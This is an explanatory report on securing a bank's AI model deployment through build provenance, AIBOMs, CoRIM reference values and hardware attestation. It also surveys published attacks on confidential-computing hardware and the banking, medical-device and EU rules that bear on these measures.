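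Under SLSA, a package's level does not cover its dependencies. The loan summariser's image could reach level 3 while containing a Python package with no build record. The bank can use the AIBOM to find each dependency and check its level separately. Even then, a high level does not show that the code is safe, because a hardened platform will build malicious source code as written.

### Reference values: CoRIM

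The verifier needs the expected measurements in a format it can read. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the IETF is developing, called CoRIM. A CoRIM is a compact file, usually signed, that can describe hardware, firmware and software. It can also include an expiry date and links to related files, so the bank could link its reference values to the AIBOM.

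CoRIM is not yet a standard. Draft 12 came out on 1 November 2026, when the working group was holding its last call for comments. NVIDIA already uses the format to share reference measurements for some devices.

The draft describes how a verifier should combine statements from several parties:

1. It records the server's claims about itself and notes that they came from the server.
2. It compares those claims with the reference values. If one matches, it notes that the supplier of the reference value agrees.
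3. If the claims meet a supplier's conditions, it adds further facts from that supplier, such as a certification of the firmware.

The bank then uses its own policy to decide whether the result is good enough. A CoRIM can set a minimum security version instead of one exact value, so a firmware update won't necessarily cause a failure. But a verifier must reject the whole file if it does not recognise the file's profile, a set of rules for a particular kind of device, so two products that both support CoRIM may still be unable to exchange reference values.

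### From build to decryption key

Suppose the bank releases version 2.0 of the loan summariser on a confidential virtual machine, with the weights encrypted in cloud storage.

1. **Build.** The build service takes a fixed commit of the source code and a lock file that gives a hash for every package. It refuses any package with a different hash, then produces a read-only image containing the operating system, the inference server and the packages.
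2. **Sign.** The build service signs the in-toto statement, and the engineers sign the AIBOM. They also encrypt the weights and adapter, and store the decryption key in the bank's key service.
3. **Publish reference values.** An engineer calculates the launch measurement from the image, the virtual firmware and the server's settings. The bank publishes it in a signed CoRIM with the hash of the model manifest, which lists the hashes of the unencrypted model files. The processor and GPU makers supply the values for their own firmware.
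4. **Request admission.** Kubernetes asks to start the image. Admission control checks that the image is on the approved list and that its build record names the bank's build service and repository.
5. **Attest.** The virtual machine starts and creates a key pair in protected memory. It sends the verifier a report that includes the nonce and a hash of its public key. The verifier compares the report with the reference values.
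6. **Release the key.** If the report passes, the key service encrypts the model's decryption key with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can open it.
7. **Check the model.** The start-up program decrypts the weights and adapter, hashes them and requests a second report containing the manifest's hash. If that hash also matches, the server gets a short-lived credential for the loan database.
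8. **Log the decision.** The verifier stores both reports, the version of the reference values, the result, the time and the AIBOM's identifier.

The second report is necessary because the virtual machine cannot hash the unencrypted weights until it has the key. The bank should use different keys to sign build records and reference values, and keep the keys on different systems. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the build service could both build a malicious image and approve it.

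### What happens if one package changes?

Suppose an attacker alters page-tools, the package that handles scanned pages, so that it sends customers' files to another server. Where the chain stops the change depends on when the attacker makes it.

| Where the attacker changes page-tools | What happens |
|---|---|
| On the package index, before the build | The hash differs from the lock file, so the build stops |
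| In an image built on the attacker's own machine | The image has no signed record from the bank's build service, so admission control refuses it |
| In an image started by an attacker who controls Kubernetes and skips admission control | The launch measurement differs, so the key service withholds the key |
| On a running server's disk | The altered block fails the image's hash tree, so Linux refuses to read it |
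| In a running server's memory | This chain does not detect it |
| In an official release that the bank then approves | Nothing stops it, because the altered package is part of the reference values |

In the third case, the altered package changes the image's root hash, which changes the launch measurement. The attacker's server runs but cannot decrypt the weights or reach the loan database. The bank therefore benefits from checking at both admission and key release. Admission control catches ordinary mistakes early and gives a clear reason for the rejection, but whoever controls the cluster may be able to switch it off, whereas the key service runs outside the cluster.

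The last case resembles both 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, in which malicious versions appeared on PyPI as official releases. A waiting period and a code review before approval defend against this better than another signature would.

### C8s: attestation before joining a cluster

*C8s*, published by Confidential.ai in April 2026, applies a similar chain to a whole Kubernetes cluster. In Kubernetes, a control plane assigns pods, which are groups of one or more containers, to machines called nodes. Nodes normally run whatever pods they are assigned. In many cloud services, the provider runs the control plane and customers cannot attest it, so C8s treats it as a possible attacker.

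In one arrangement, a service running in its own confidential virtual machine issues the certificates that pods need to communicate. Each node is also a confidential virtual machine and must attest before it receives a credential. Each pod on the node then gets a certificate based on the node's report and a hash of the pod's container image. A rogue node could start, but other nodes would refuse its connections.

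By default, C8s instead gives every pod its own confidential virtual machine, and each pod attests directly. The pod downloads its container image after the launch measurement, so that measurement doesn't cover the image. C8s can close this gap by including a list of approved image hashes in the measured settings, but the bank would then need a new reference value whenever the list changed. Alternatively, the settings can include the bank's public key, so that the pod accepts any image the bank has signed. This is easier to run, but the pod would still accept an old signed image with a known flaw.

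C8s releases a decryption key only if three conditions hold:

- The virtual machine's launch measurement and firmware version are acceptable.
- The container image is approved.
- The key's own policy allows its release to that combination.

In the recommended mode, the key's owner checks the evidence independently and encrypts the key for the requesting pod. The certificate service passes on the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it, so an attacker who took over that service would not get the key this way.

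Certificates last for hours, and a pod must attest again to renew one. If the certificate service fails, existing pods keep working until their certificates expire, but new pods cannot join.

The paper on C8s argues that this design resists a list of attacks, but it reports no tests of security, speed or reliability. Its comparison of the two arrangements gives rough estimates:

| | One virtual machine per node | One virtual machine per pod |
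|---|---|---|
| Separation between pods | The Linux kernel | Hardware |
| Start-up | Seconds | Adds a virtual machine's boot time, plus tens of seconds if the cloud has to create the machine |
| Extra memory | Low | Typically a few hundred megabytes per pod |
| GPUs | Pods on a node can share them | Each pod needs a whole GPU or a hardware partition of one |

Separate virtual machines would suit the loan summariser, because it already needs whole GPUs and the extra memory hardly matters for a 140 GB model. A bank with hundreds of small services might prefer confidential nodes.

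The paper is also inconsistent about who signs the list of approved images. It is the certificate service in one passage and a separate build system called Kettle in another. The bank would need to settle this before using the design, because whoever holds the signing key can approve software for the cluster.

### Three proposals for signed AIBOMs

In the bank's example, an engineer signs the AIBOM, so its accuracy depends on what the engineer knows. AIBoMGen moves this job to the training platform. Users upload a dataset, a starting model and settings, but they cannot run their own code on the training machines. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and an in-toto record.

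Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on one computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3060, a consumer GPU. Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The delay would be longer for the bank's model, because hashing 140 GB alone takes over a minute. The researchers report that AIBoMGen reliably detects altered files, but they support this mainly by explaining how the hashes and signatures work, and they don't report how many attacks they tried.

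AIBoMGen does not use hardware attestation, so anyone relying on its AIBOMs has to trust the operator, and an intruder who stole the platform's signing key could forge them. It also supports only certain image and table-based tasks in the TensorFlow library, so the bank could not use it to fine-tune the loan summariser. The researchers restricted it deliberately because users who could run their own code might falsify the record. They suggest that trusted hardware could later allow them to loosen this restriction.

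TAIBOM, the October 2025 proposal for an inventory with stronger guarantees, covers more of the system's life. It defines signed records for datasets, training code, weights, settings and the software that runs the model, and links each record to those it depends on. Safronov and colleagues compare its design with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting altered data, detecting altered systems and tracing software flaws. The comparison includes no experiment and understates the abilities of SPDX 3.0, which can link a model to its training data.

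TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing a signature after someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned. For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample of the data. That would detect widespread corruption but would probably miss a small attack. If the bank checked a random 1% of blocks, it would have a 1% chance of catching a single altered block and about a 63% chance of catching at least one if 100 were altered.

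*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive tests of the three. Its AIBOM is designed for trusted research environments, the secure systems where researchers analyse data such as patient records. Software agents inside each job record its packages, model and container before, during and after the run, and hash the results.

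The researchers used these records to rebuild software at four sites and compared the components' hashes. They report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity". In a cross-site audit, three of the four sites rebuilt bit-for-bit identical containers. The automated system also cut analyst time per validation from 110 minutes to 41.

These were controlled tests that replayed existing workflows, so they don't show how the system would perform in daily use at several institutions. The agents run in the same container as the job they record, so an intruder who took over the container could interfere with them and cause the signed AIBOM to contain false information. The bank could reduce this risk by measuring the agents at launch and running them where the job cannot alter them.

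### Why a mismatch is hard to interpret

Suppose the bank's verifier expects a launch measurement beginning 9f3a and receives one beginning 07be. An altered page-tools package could cause the mismatch, but so could a harmless change in the number of virtual processors. A hash does not show how large a change was or which part changed.

If a server has an event log, the engineers can look for the first unfamiliar entry. If it has only a single launch measurement, they have to guess the cause. They could calculate the values for other server sizes, earlier firmware and the previous image, then check whether any begins with 07be. It would be quicker to calculate these values in advance and store each with a description.

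Rebuilding the image from the same source may not produce the same hash, because builds often insert the current time or store files in a different order. Builds can also download newer components. Radanliev and colleagues traced some of the differences they found to operating-system libraries missing from the original record. If a score of 98.7% meant that 1.3% of components differed, a 300-component image would have about four differing components, and even one would change the launch measurement.

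The bank can make its builds more repeatable by pinning every version, setting a constant date and sorting the files. An outside auditor could then rebuild the image and get the same measurement. Training is harder to repeat because GPU calculations can vary slightly from run to run, so an auditor who retrains a model may get different weights even if the training record is accurate.

Some reference values have to come from suppliers. Birkholz and colleagues expect each supplier to describe only part of a machine, ideally the part it knows best. If the cloud provider updates its virtual firmware on Tuesday and publishes the new reference value on Friday, every server that restarts in between will fail the check. If the provider never publishes one, the bank could start a server it believes to be clean and record the result as its reference value. Later changes would then be detected, but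 any malware already in the firmware would pass the check. The bank should ask for reference values, and for notice of changes, before signing the contract.

### When researchers announce a new flaw

Suppose researchers announce a serious flaw in page-tools 2.4 on a Thursday morning. With all these records, the bank's security team can trace it:

1. They search the AIBOMs and find three images that contain page-tools 2.4.
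2. They look up the launch measurements for those images.
3. They search the attestation log for those measurements and find 41 servers, of which 29 are still running.
4. They list the keys and credentials that each of the 41 servers received.

An inventory of current systems would miss the 12 servers that have stopped, and attackers who knew about the flaw early could have stolen credentials from those too.

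The search depends on correctly matching flaws to components. Radanliev and colleagues matched 181 known flaws to an inventory of 6,520 components from 17 workflows. They report 96.2% precision and 91.4% recall, so their system missed about one match in 12, mainly because of undocumented components and unclear version numbers in older containers. They benchmarked the system against two existing scanners, which may miss some of the same matches.

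A correct match does not mean that attackers can exploit the flaw. Suppliers can publish a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a flaw affects a particular product. If the flaw is in a function for reading spreadsheets and the loan summariser accepts only scanned pages, the team may be able to wait for the next planned update. The team should still confirm this itself, since the supplier may not know how the bank uses the package.

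If the flaw is accidental and the risk is moderate, the team should first build and approve a fixed image, then replace the servers in turn, and then delete the old reference values. If page-tools is malicious, the team should cut off the 41 servers immediately, accept the outage, and replace every password and key those servers received. In a system like C8s, a withdrawn server could otherwise keep a valid certificate for several hours.

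The team also needs to check whether the bank used the package to train models, and TAIBOM's links from training code to weights would help. An accidental flaw in a training library usually does not affect the finished weights, but a malicious library could have altered them. If the package was malicious, the bank may have to retrain the adapter even though no running server has the package.

The attestation log covers only machines that attest, so the team has to search build logs and staff laptops separately.

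## Can attestation evidence be forged?

Researchers have forged attestation evidence several times, usually by stealing the key that signs it. All the bank's checks on the loan summariser's server depend on a signature from hardware. Someone with a stolen signing key can write a report containing the bank's approved launch measurement, the current nonce and their own public key, then sign it on an ordinary computer. The bank's key service would treat that computer as an approved server and give it the key to the weights.

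### TEE.fail

The most important recent example is TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed in October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report stealing signing keys from fully updated Intel servers. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A small device between a memory module and the mainboard records the encrypted data passing between them.

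Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts. The time needed is about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware, and three minutes according to a news report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

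The attack works because Intel's server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value. An observer who sees a value repeat learns that the data repeated, and the researchers could recover secret keys from such patterns. Intel's earlier PC chips used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server chips use the weaker method to protect up to 1 TB.

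On Intel machines, researchers recovered the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on an unprotected computer. According to the Ritual employee's essay, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest. Requiring servers to run recent firmware would not have caught the forgery.

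The researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key, but they did extract signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent Zen 5 processor. A similar attack on the loan summariser could expose its private TLS key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server even though the server's attestation report was genuine.

### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

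Chuang and colleagues also ran AI workloads outside any protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They tested a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, both hosted with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX.

The researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without stealing a key from a GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run the approved software, which would normally check which GPU it is connected to. The researchers told SecurityWeek that confidential virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*).

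A dishonest cloud provider could run the bank's loan summariser on a GPU in ordinary mode and read customers' files from the GPU's memory, while the bank's verifier still received valid signatures from both Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

The researchers also tested the attack on blockchain services, including BuilderNet, which Flashbots runs for the Ethereum network. Flashbots replied that the test used a lab instance and that its production system doesn't let operators run machines outside vetted clouds. That is a fair defence, but it means BuilderNet relies on the security of those data centres as well as on the chip.

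### WireTap, Battering RAM and BadRAM

TEE.fail followed three other attacks on the connection between processor and memory. WireTap's equipment also cost less than $1,000, and the attack took less than 45 minutes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the Battering RAM device as low-cost.

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
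| BadRAM (2024) | A memory module that misreports its size; in some cases, software alone | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | A device on the memory connection | Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory | Forge SGX reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device on the memory connection | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Read and change protected memory |
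| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the memory connection, and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Forge Intel reports and steal keys from AMD virtual machines |

AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware check at start-up for this kind of memory fault. Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether the check ran, so the bank's verifier can require it. But Battering RAM's device creates the fault only after start-up, so it passes the check.

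### Stealing AMD's key with software

Shen and Qin's attack needs no physical access. It works on AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. The attack extracts a secret called the root seed, which the attacker can then use to forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

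AMD had designed SEV-SNP to survive stolen keys. In the older SEV, each chip had one permanent attestation key. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) showed that an attacker could extract private keys through firmware flaws, and that updating the firmware didn't solve the problem, because an attacker could reinstall the faulty version, take the key and forge a report for the fixed one.

SEV-SNP therefore gives each firmware version a different key. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root seed and hashes it repeatedly, more times for older versions:

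```
seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 - v) times
```

Version 200's seed is the root seed hashed 55 times, and version 199's seed is the root seed hashed 56 times. An attacker who breaks version 199 would have to reverse a hash to find version 200's seed, which is infeasible. But anyone who has the root seed can calculate the seed for every version.

Shen and Qin combined two flaws to reach the root seed. One lets an attacker run their own code on Milan's secure processor by loading old firmware. AMD knew of this flaw in 2021 and issued newer firmware with a higher version number. But the faulty code is permanently built into the chip, and Milan doesn't prevent anyone from reinstalling the old firmware. The other flaw is in the fuses that store the root seed. AMD stopped software from reading the fuses but not from writing to them, which let Shen and Qin recover the seed.

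AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the old-firmware attack a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says is not possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw in April 2026, AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the new attack depends on the old-firmware attack.

That answer is hard to accept. An attacker can still install the old firmware, so AMD's 2021 fix relied on the root seed staying secret. Requiring modern firmware doesn't protect the bank either, because the attacker can forge the version number in the report.

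This attack undermines SEV-SNP's design more seriously than TEE.fail does, even though it affects fewer processors. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from whoever controls the host's software, and this attack requires only that control. An intruder who took over the provider's management system could carry it out remotely.

Newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that blocks the old-firmware attack, but Shen and Qin did not test whether the fuses in these processors have the same flaw. The bank should require a newer processor for the loan summariser. AMD uses a separate certificate chain for each processor generation, so the verifier can reject every report from a Milan chip, whatever firmware version the report lists.

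### More software flaws in 2026

Researchers continue to find flaws in newer AMD chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, most of them released in November and December 2025, for four series of server processors. In May 2026, AMD (2026) announced fixes for further EPYC flaws, one of which could let a local administrator run code on the secure processor. Versioned keys can handle such cases. Once a fix is out, the bank can raise its minimum version, and an attacker who exploited the old firmware can't produce the new key unless they also have the root seed.

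TPMs had a similar problem. In August 2026, CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) disclosed two flaws that Intel researchers had found in the sample code many TPM makers use. An attacker with privileged access to a server could obtain a certificate for a false TPM key, then use that key to sign false records of what the server had started.

AMD and Intel confirmed that the flaws affected their products, and several vendors released fixes. On 12 August, CERT/CC listed 31 of the 37 organisations it had contacted as "unknown", including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists fixes for its small EPYC 4004 and 4005 servers and many desktop processors, but not for the larger EPYC chips that cloud providers use for SEV-SNP.

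Whoever issues certificates for TPM keys can block the attack that uses one of these flaws, even before the TPMs receive an update, by checking that the key really belongs to the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes this check. If the bank issues these certificates itself, it should add the check and review the certificates it has already issued.

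An attacker can sometimes compromise a machine without forging its report. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine a set of tables describing its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious host uses these programs to run its own code in the kernel. If the launch measurement doesn't cover the tables, the report is genuine even though the machine is compromised. According to the Ritual employee's essay, TDX can record the tables in one of its registers, but Google's cloud published no signed reference values for them. The bank should ask its provider whether the measurements cover these tables.

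### Who should protect against physical attacks?

Intel and AMD both say that attacks like TEE.fail are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to resist. Intel had said so before and repeats it in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

Schneier, a security writer, disagrees, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Cloud customers buy this protection because another company has physical control of the machine.

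The chip makers have been consistent in their technical documents, and their products do resist some physical attacks. For example, memory encryption makes it much harder to learn anything from a stolen memory module. But Schneier's criticism applies to how people often describe confidential computing, as a way to use a cloud without trusting its operator. After TEE.fail, that description is wrong for any operator willing to open a server.

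How much this matters to the bank depends on the operator. Large cloud companies have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and would lose a great deal of business if customers learned they had attacked their own servers. A small company that rents out GPUs from a shared building may have few of these protections. The risk is greatest in blockchain networks where anyone can add a machine, because an attacker can buy a server and attack it at home. WireTap recommends that these networks restrict who can add machines.

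A government could also order a large provider to cooperate in secret. The Ritual employee considers this threat harder to detect than a device on the memory connection, because the order would go through the provider's lawyers and no customer would find out. The essay also suggests that governments could demand signing keys from chip makers, but calls this speculative.

### Revoking stolen keys

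*Insecure Until Proven Updated* describes extracting keys from AMD chips and giving them to AMD so that it could revoke the matching certificates. Once AMD revokes a certificate, a verifier that checks for revocation will reject anything signed with the matching key.

A criminal would not disclose the theft, and a forged report contains nothing that marks it as false, so the chip maker may not learn of the theft until somebody notices its effects. Revoking one key also leaves the hardware flaw in place. Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption in current processors through an update, so an attacker who still has the server could repeat TEE.fail. A Milan chip's root seed is permanent, so after a theft the only safe response is to stop accepting evidence from that chip.

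The bank can make a stolen key less useful. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. If the bank accepted only the chips it rents, a key stolen from someone else's server would not work. The bank can't check this when the provider uses the AMD signing key whose certificate omits the chip's identity. The bank can also limit each server's credential to a few loan files at a time, and investigate if one chip's identity appears in two places at once.

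### Proving where a machine is

An attestation report identifies the chip maker and the software, but not where the server is located. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual employee points out that anyone could run it on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, a method that combines the processor's report with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the start-up measurements in the two records. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need matching TPM evidence from the provider's data centre.

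The researchers, most of whom work at Flashbots, built it for TDX servers in Google's cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for recording software after launch. It also depends on secure TPMs, so flaws like those disclosed in August could undermine it.

The method assumes that the provider is a trusted third party with no reason to attack its own servers. It would help the bank's regulator check that the bank uses a reputable cloud, and help the bank detect an outsider with a forged report. It does not protect against a provider that cheats, because the provider controls both the building and the TPM certificates.

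A separate scheme, also called Proof of Cloud, uses witnesses to vouch for a machine's location. Under Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and cancels the old statement, which would help after a theft. The Ritual employee reports that Intel's scheme is optional and that Intel had not yet released tools for it.

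### Stronger memory encryption

The lasting solution to TEE.fail is to encrypt the same data to a different value each time. Intel's earlier PC chips did this for a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues say doing it for a terabyte needs more research, and they expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newer chips, prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. This stops software attacks that look for repeated values in that memory, but it did not stop TEE.fail, because that attack uses a device to read the values after they leave the processor.

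### Signatures after quantum computers

Attestation reports, build records and model signatures all use public-key signatures. SEV-SNP signs its reports with ECDSA P-384, according to Asad and colleagues. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, letting an attacker forge reports from any chip without physical access to it. No such computer is known to exist, but servers bought today may still be in use when one does.

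The bank can replace its own signatures on AIBOMs and build records fairly easily, but hardware is harder to change. Shen and Qin found that AMD's secure processor checks its firmware with RSA signatures, which a quantum computer could also break, and that the code for this first check is permanent. The bank should therefore ask about post-quantum signatures before it signs a long contract for servers.

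ML-DSA, the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, relies on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST published it as FIPS 204 in August 2024, and US agencies advise organisations to prepare to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

The bank has no reason to delay its move to ML-DSA, but it should avoid systems that can use only one signature method. For records that have to last many years, such as the signature on a model, it could add an ML-DSA signature alongside the existing one and require both to be valid, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated methods.

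## What do the rules for banks, medical devices, defence and infrastructure require?

Laws and supervisors ask for some of the measures that protect the loan summariser, but much of the protection is good practice that no law requires. One rule may call for a model inventory, another for a bill of materials, a supplier's signed statement or attestation by hardware. Meeting one of these demands may not help the bank meet the others.

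### Banks in the United States

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also issued it.

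The guidance still includes the model inventory. It describes keeping comprehensive information on models in use or under development as common industry practice. Under the guidance, an inventory is effective if the bank can use it to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together. The bank decides which fields to include.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote preserves their power to act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk, so they could still act against a bank that lost money through a model it had forgotten it was running.

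Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance probably covers the bank's fraud detector, but it does not cover the loan summariser or the marketing chatbot. The exclusion makes some sense for validation, which much of the guidance concerns. Validation often means comparing a model's estimates with what later happened, and a summary of a loan file has no later outcome to compare it with. But this is a weak reason to leave generative AI out of the inventory, because the bank can list a system without knowing how to validate it. The footnote does tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for excluded systems.

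SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methods, and recommends that the bank learn what it can about the design and development data, then monitor the results. It doesn't mention SBOMs or hardware attestation, or suggest that the bank demand a list of components.

The OCC promised in its cover bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the three agencies would "in the near future" ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned in May, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

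The OCC alone filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US administration's new name for AI of every kind. The OCC lists 16 areas that an examiner might look at, from permitted uses to internal audit. These apply mainly to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC suggests ranking systems by how much harm they could do and how much they decide on their own, rather than by how advanced they are. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

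An inventory is optional under the OCC's supervisory framework for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's inventory "may" link each system's permitted uses to its owner and provenance, and security controls "may" extend to the integrity of data and models. The law firm concludes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements.

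The bank should still expect questions about its AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June. The bank would struggle to answer them without a list of the AI it uses.

### Banks in the EU, Canada and the UK

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Article 8 requires them to identify their information and technology assets, map the critical ones and the links between them, and keep inventories that they update regularly and after every major change.

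DORA has no exception for generative AI. The loan summariser's servers and software are technology assets, and its weights would most naturally count as an information asset, which DORA defines broadly as a collection of information worth protecting.

A 2024 European Commission regulation specifies what the company must record for each technology asset, including an identifier, its location and owner, the business functions that depend on it and whether it is exposed to outside networks. The list does not include a hash. The company must also track third-party libraries, including open-source ones, and monitor their versions in services that support critical or important functions. The regulation does not use the term SBOM, but a bank with hundreds of Python packages could hardly comply without something like one.

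DORA also requires a register of all contracts for technology services. For the loan summariser, the bank would list its contracts with the cloud provider and the text-recognition company. Supervisors combine these registers to find suppliers that many financial companies share, which no single bank could do. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the largest cloud companies. But the register covers contracts for continuing services, so it would probably omit an open-weight model that the bank downloaded for free.

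The 2024 regulation requires a company's encryption policy to cover data in use where necessary. If the company can't encrypt data while using it, it must process the data in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures. A confidential virtual machine would be one way to comply, but the regulation accepts others and does not require attestation.

Canada's bank supervisor takes a different view of AI from the US regulators. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The guideline expects each institution to keep an inventory of its models, so a Canadian bank should plan to list the loan summariser. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks to keep a model inventory since May 2024 if they use their own models to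 calculate how much capital they need.

Canadian and UK supervisors, like their US counterparts, want banks to keep these inventories to manage the risk of wrong or misused models. A bank could meet their expectations with a well-kept spreadsheet that has one line for the loan summariser and doesn't mention its Python packages.

### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains the clearest SBOM requirement now in force. It covers companies that apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a "cyber device", roughly one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, applicants have had to submit an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale.

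If a hospital scanner uses a model to mark possible tumours, its SBOM should list the software that runs the model. But section 524B refers only to software components, and an ordinary SBOM can leave out files that are not code, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not list the model's weights. The FDA examines how well the model works, but a hospital can't use test results to check which weights file its scanner has loaded.

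The hospital may not see the SBOM, because section 524B requires the manufacturer to give it to the FDA, which only recommends sharing it with users. A hospital that wants to be sure of getting it should require it in the purchase contract. Many older devices have no SBOM, because the duty applies only to new applications.

The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends checking the integrity of code while it runs and using hardware-based security where possible. A manufacturer could do both inside the device without sending signed evidence to the hospital.

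### Digital products in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will extend the SBOM requirement to a much wider range of products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format for hardware and software that they sell in the EU and that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Without an SBOM, a manufacturer may struggle to tell in that time which of its products contain the flaw.

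The software bill of materials (SBOM) only has to cover top-level dependencies, as in the 2021 US minimum, so it could omit a package like LiteLLM if it was installed as a dependency of another package. Manufacturers must give the SBOM to the authorities on request but can choose whether to share it with customers.

The act excludes several kinds of product that have their own rules, including most medical devices. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, although a company that builds such software into a paid product must check it. Lawyers could dispute whether the act covers model weights sold on their own, because it defines software as consisting of computer code. Weights inside a larger product are easier to treat as part of that product.

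One of the act's security requirements resembles attestation. Products must protect programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes and report any corruption. A manufacturer could do this with a TPM and a remote verifier, or with a simpler check inside the product.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, covering software and firmware versions, hardware, pre-trained models from other companies, the origin of the training data and security measures. This documentation resembles an AIBOM written as prose. The act does not require a machine-readable format or a hash of the weights, so engineers could not search these documents for a faulty package as reliably as they could search AIBOMs.

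Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be resistant to attack. Providers choose the measures, which must, where appropriate, address poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components.

Whether the loan summariser is high-risk depends on its role. The act classes systems for judging a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. It exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, but not if they profile people. Summarising someone's income and defaults may well count as profiling. If the summariser is high-risk, a bank that builds it for its own use has a provider's duties and must write the documentation itself.

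The bank may get little help from the model's developer. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on them, but most developers of open-weight models under free licences are exempt.

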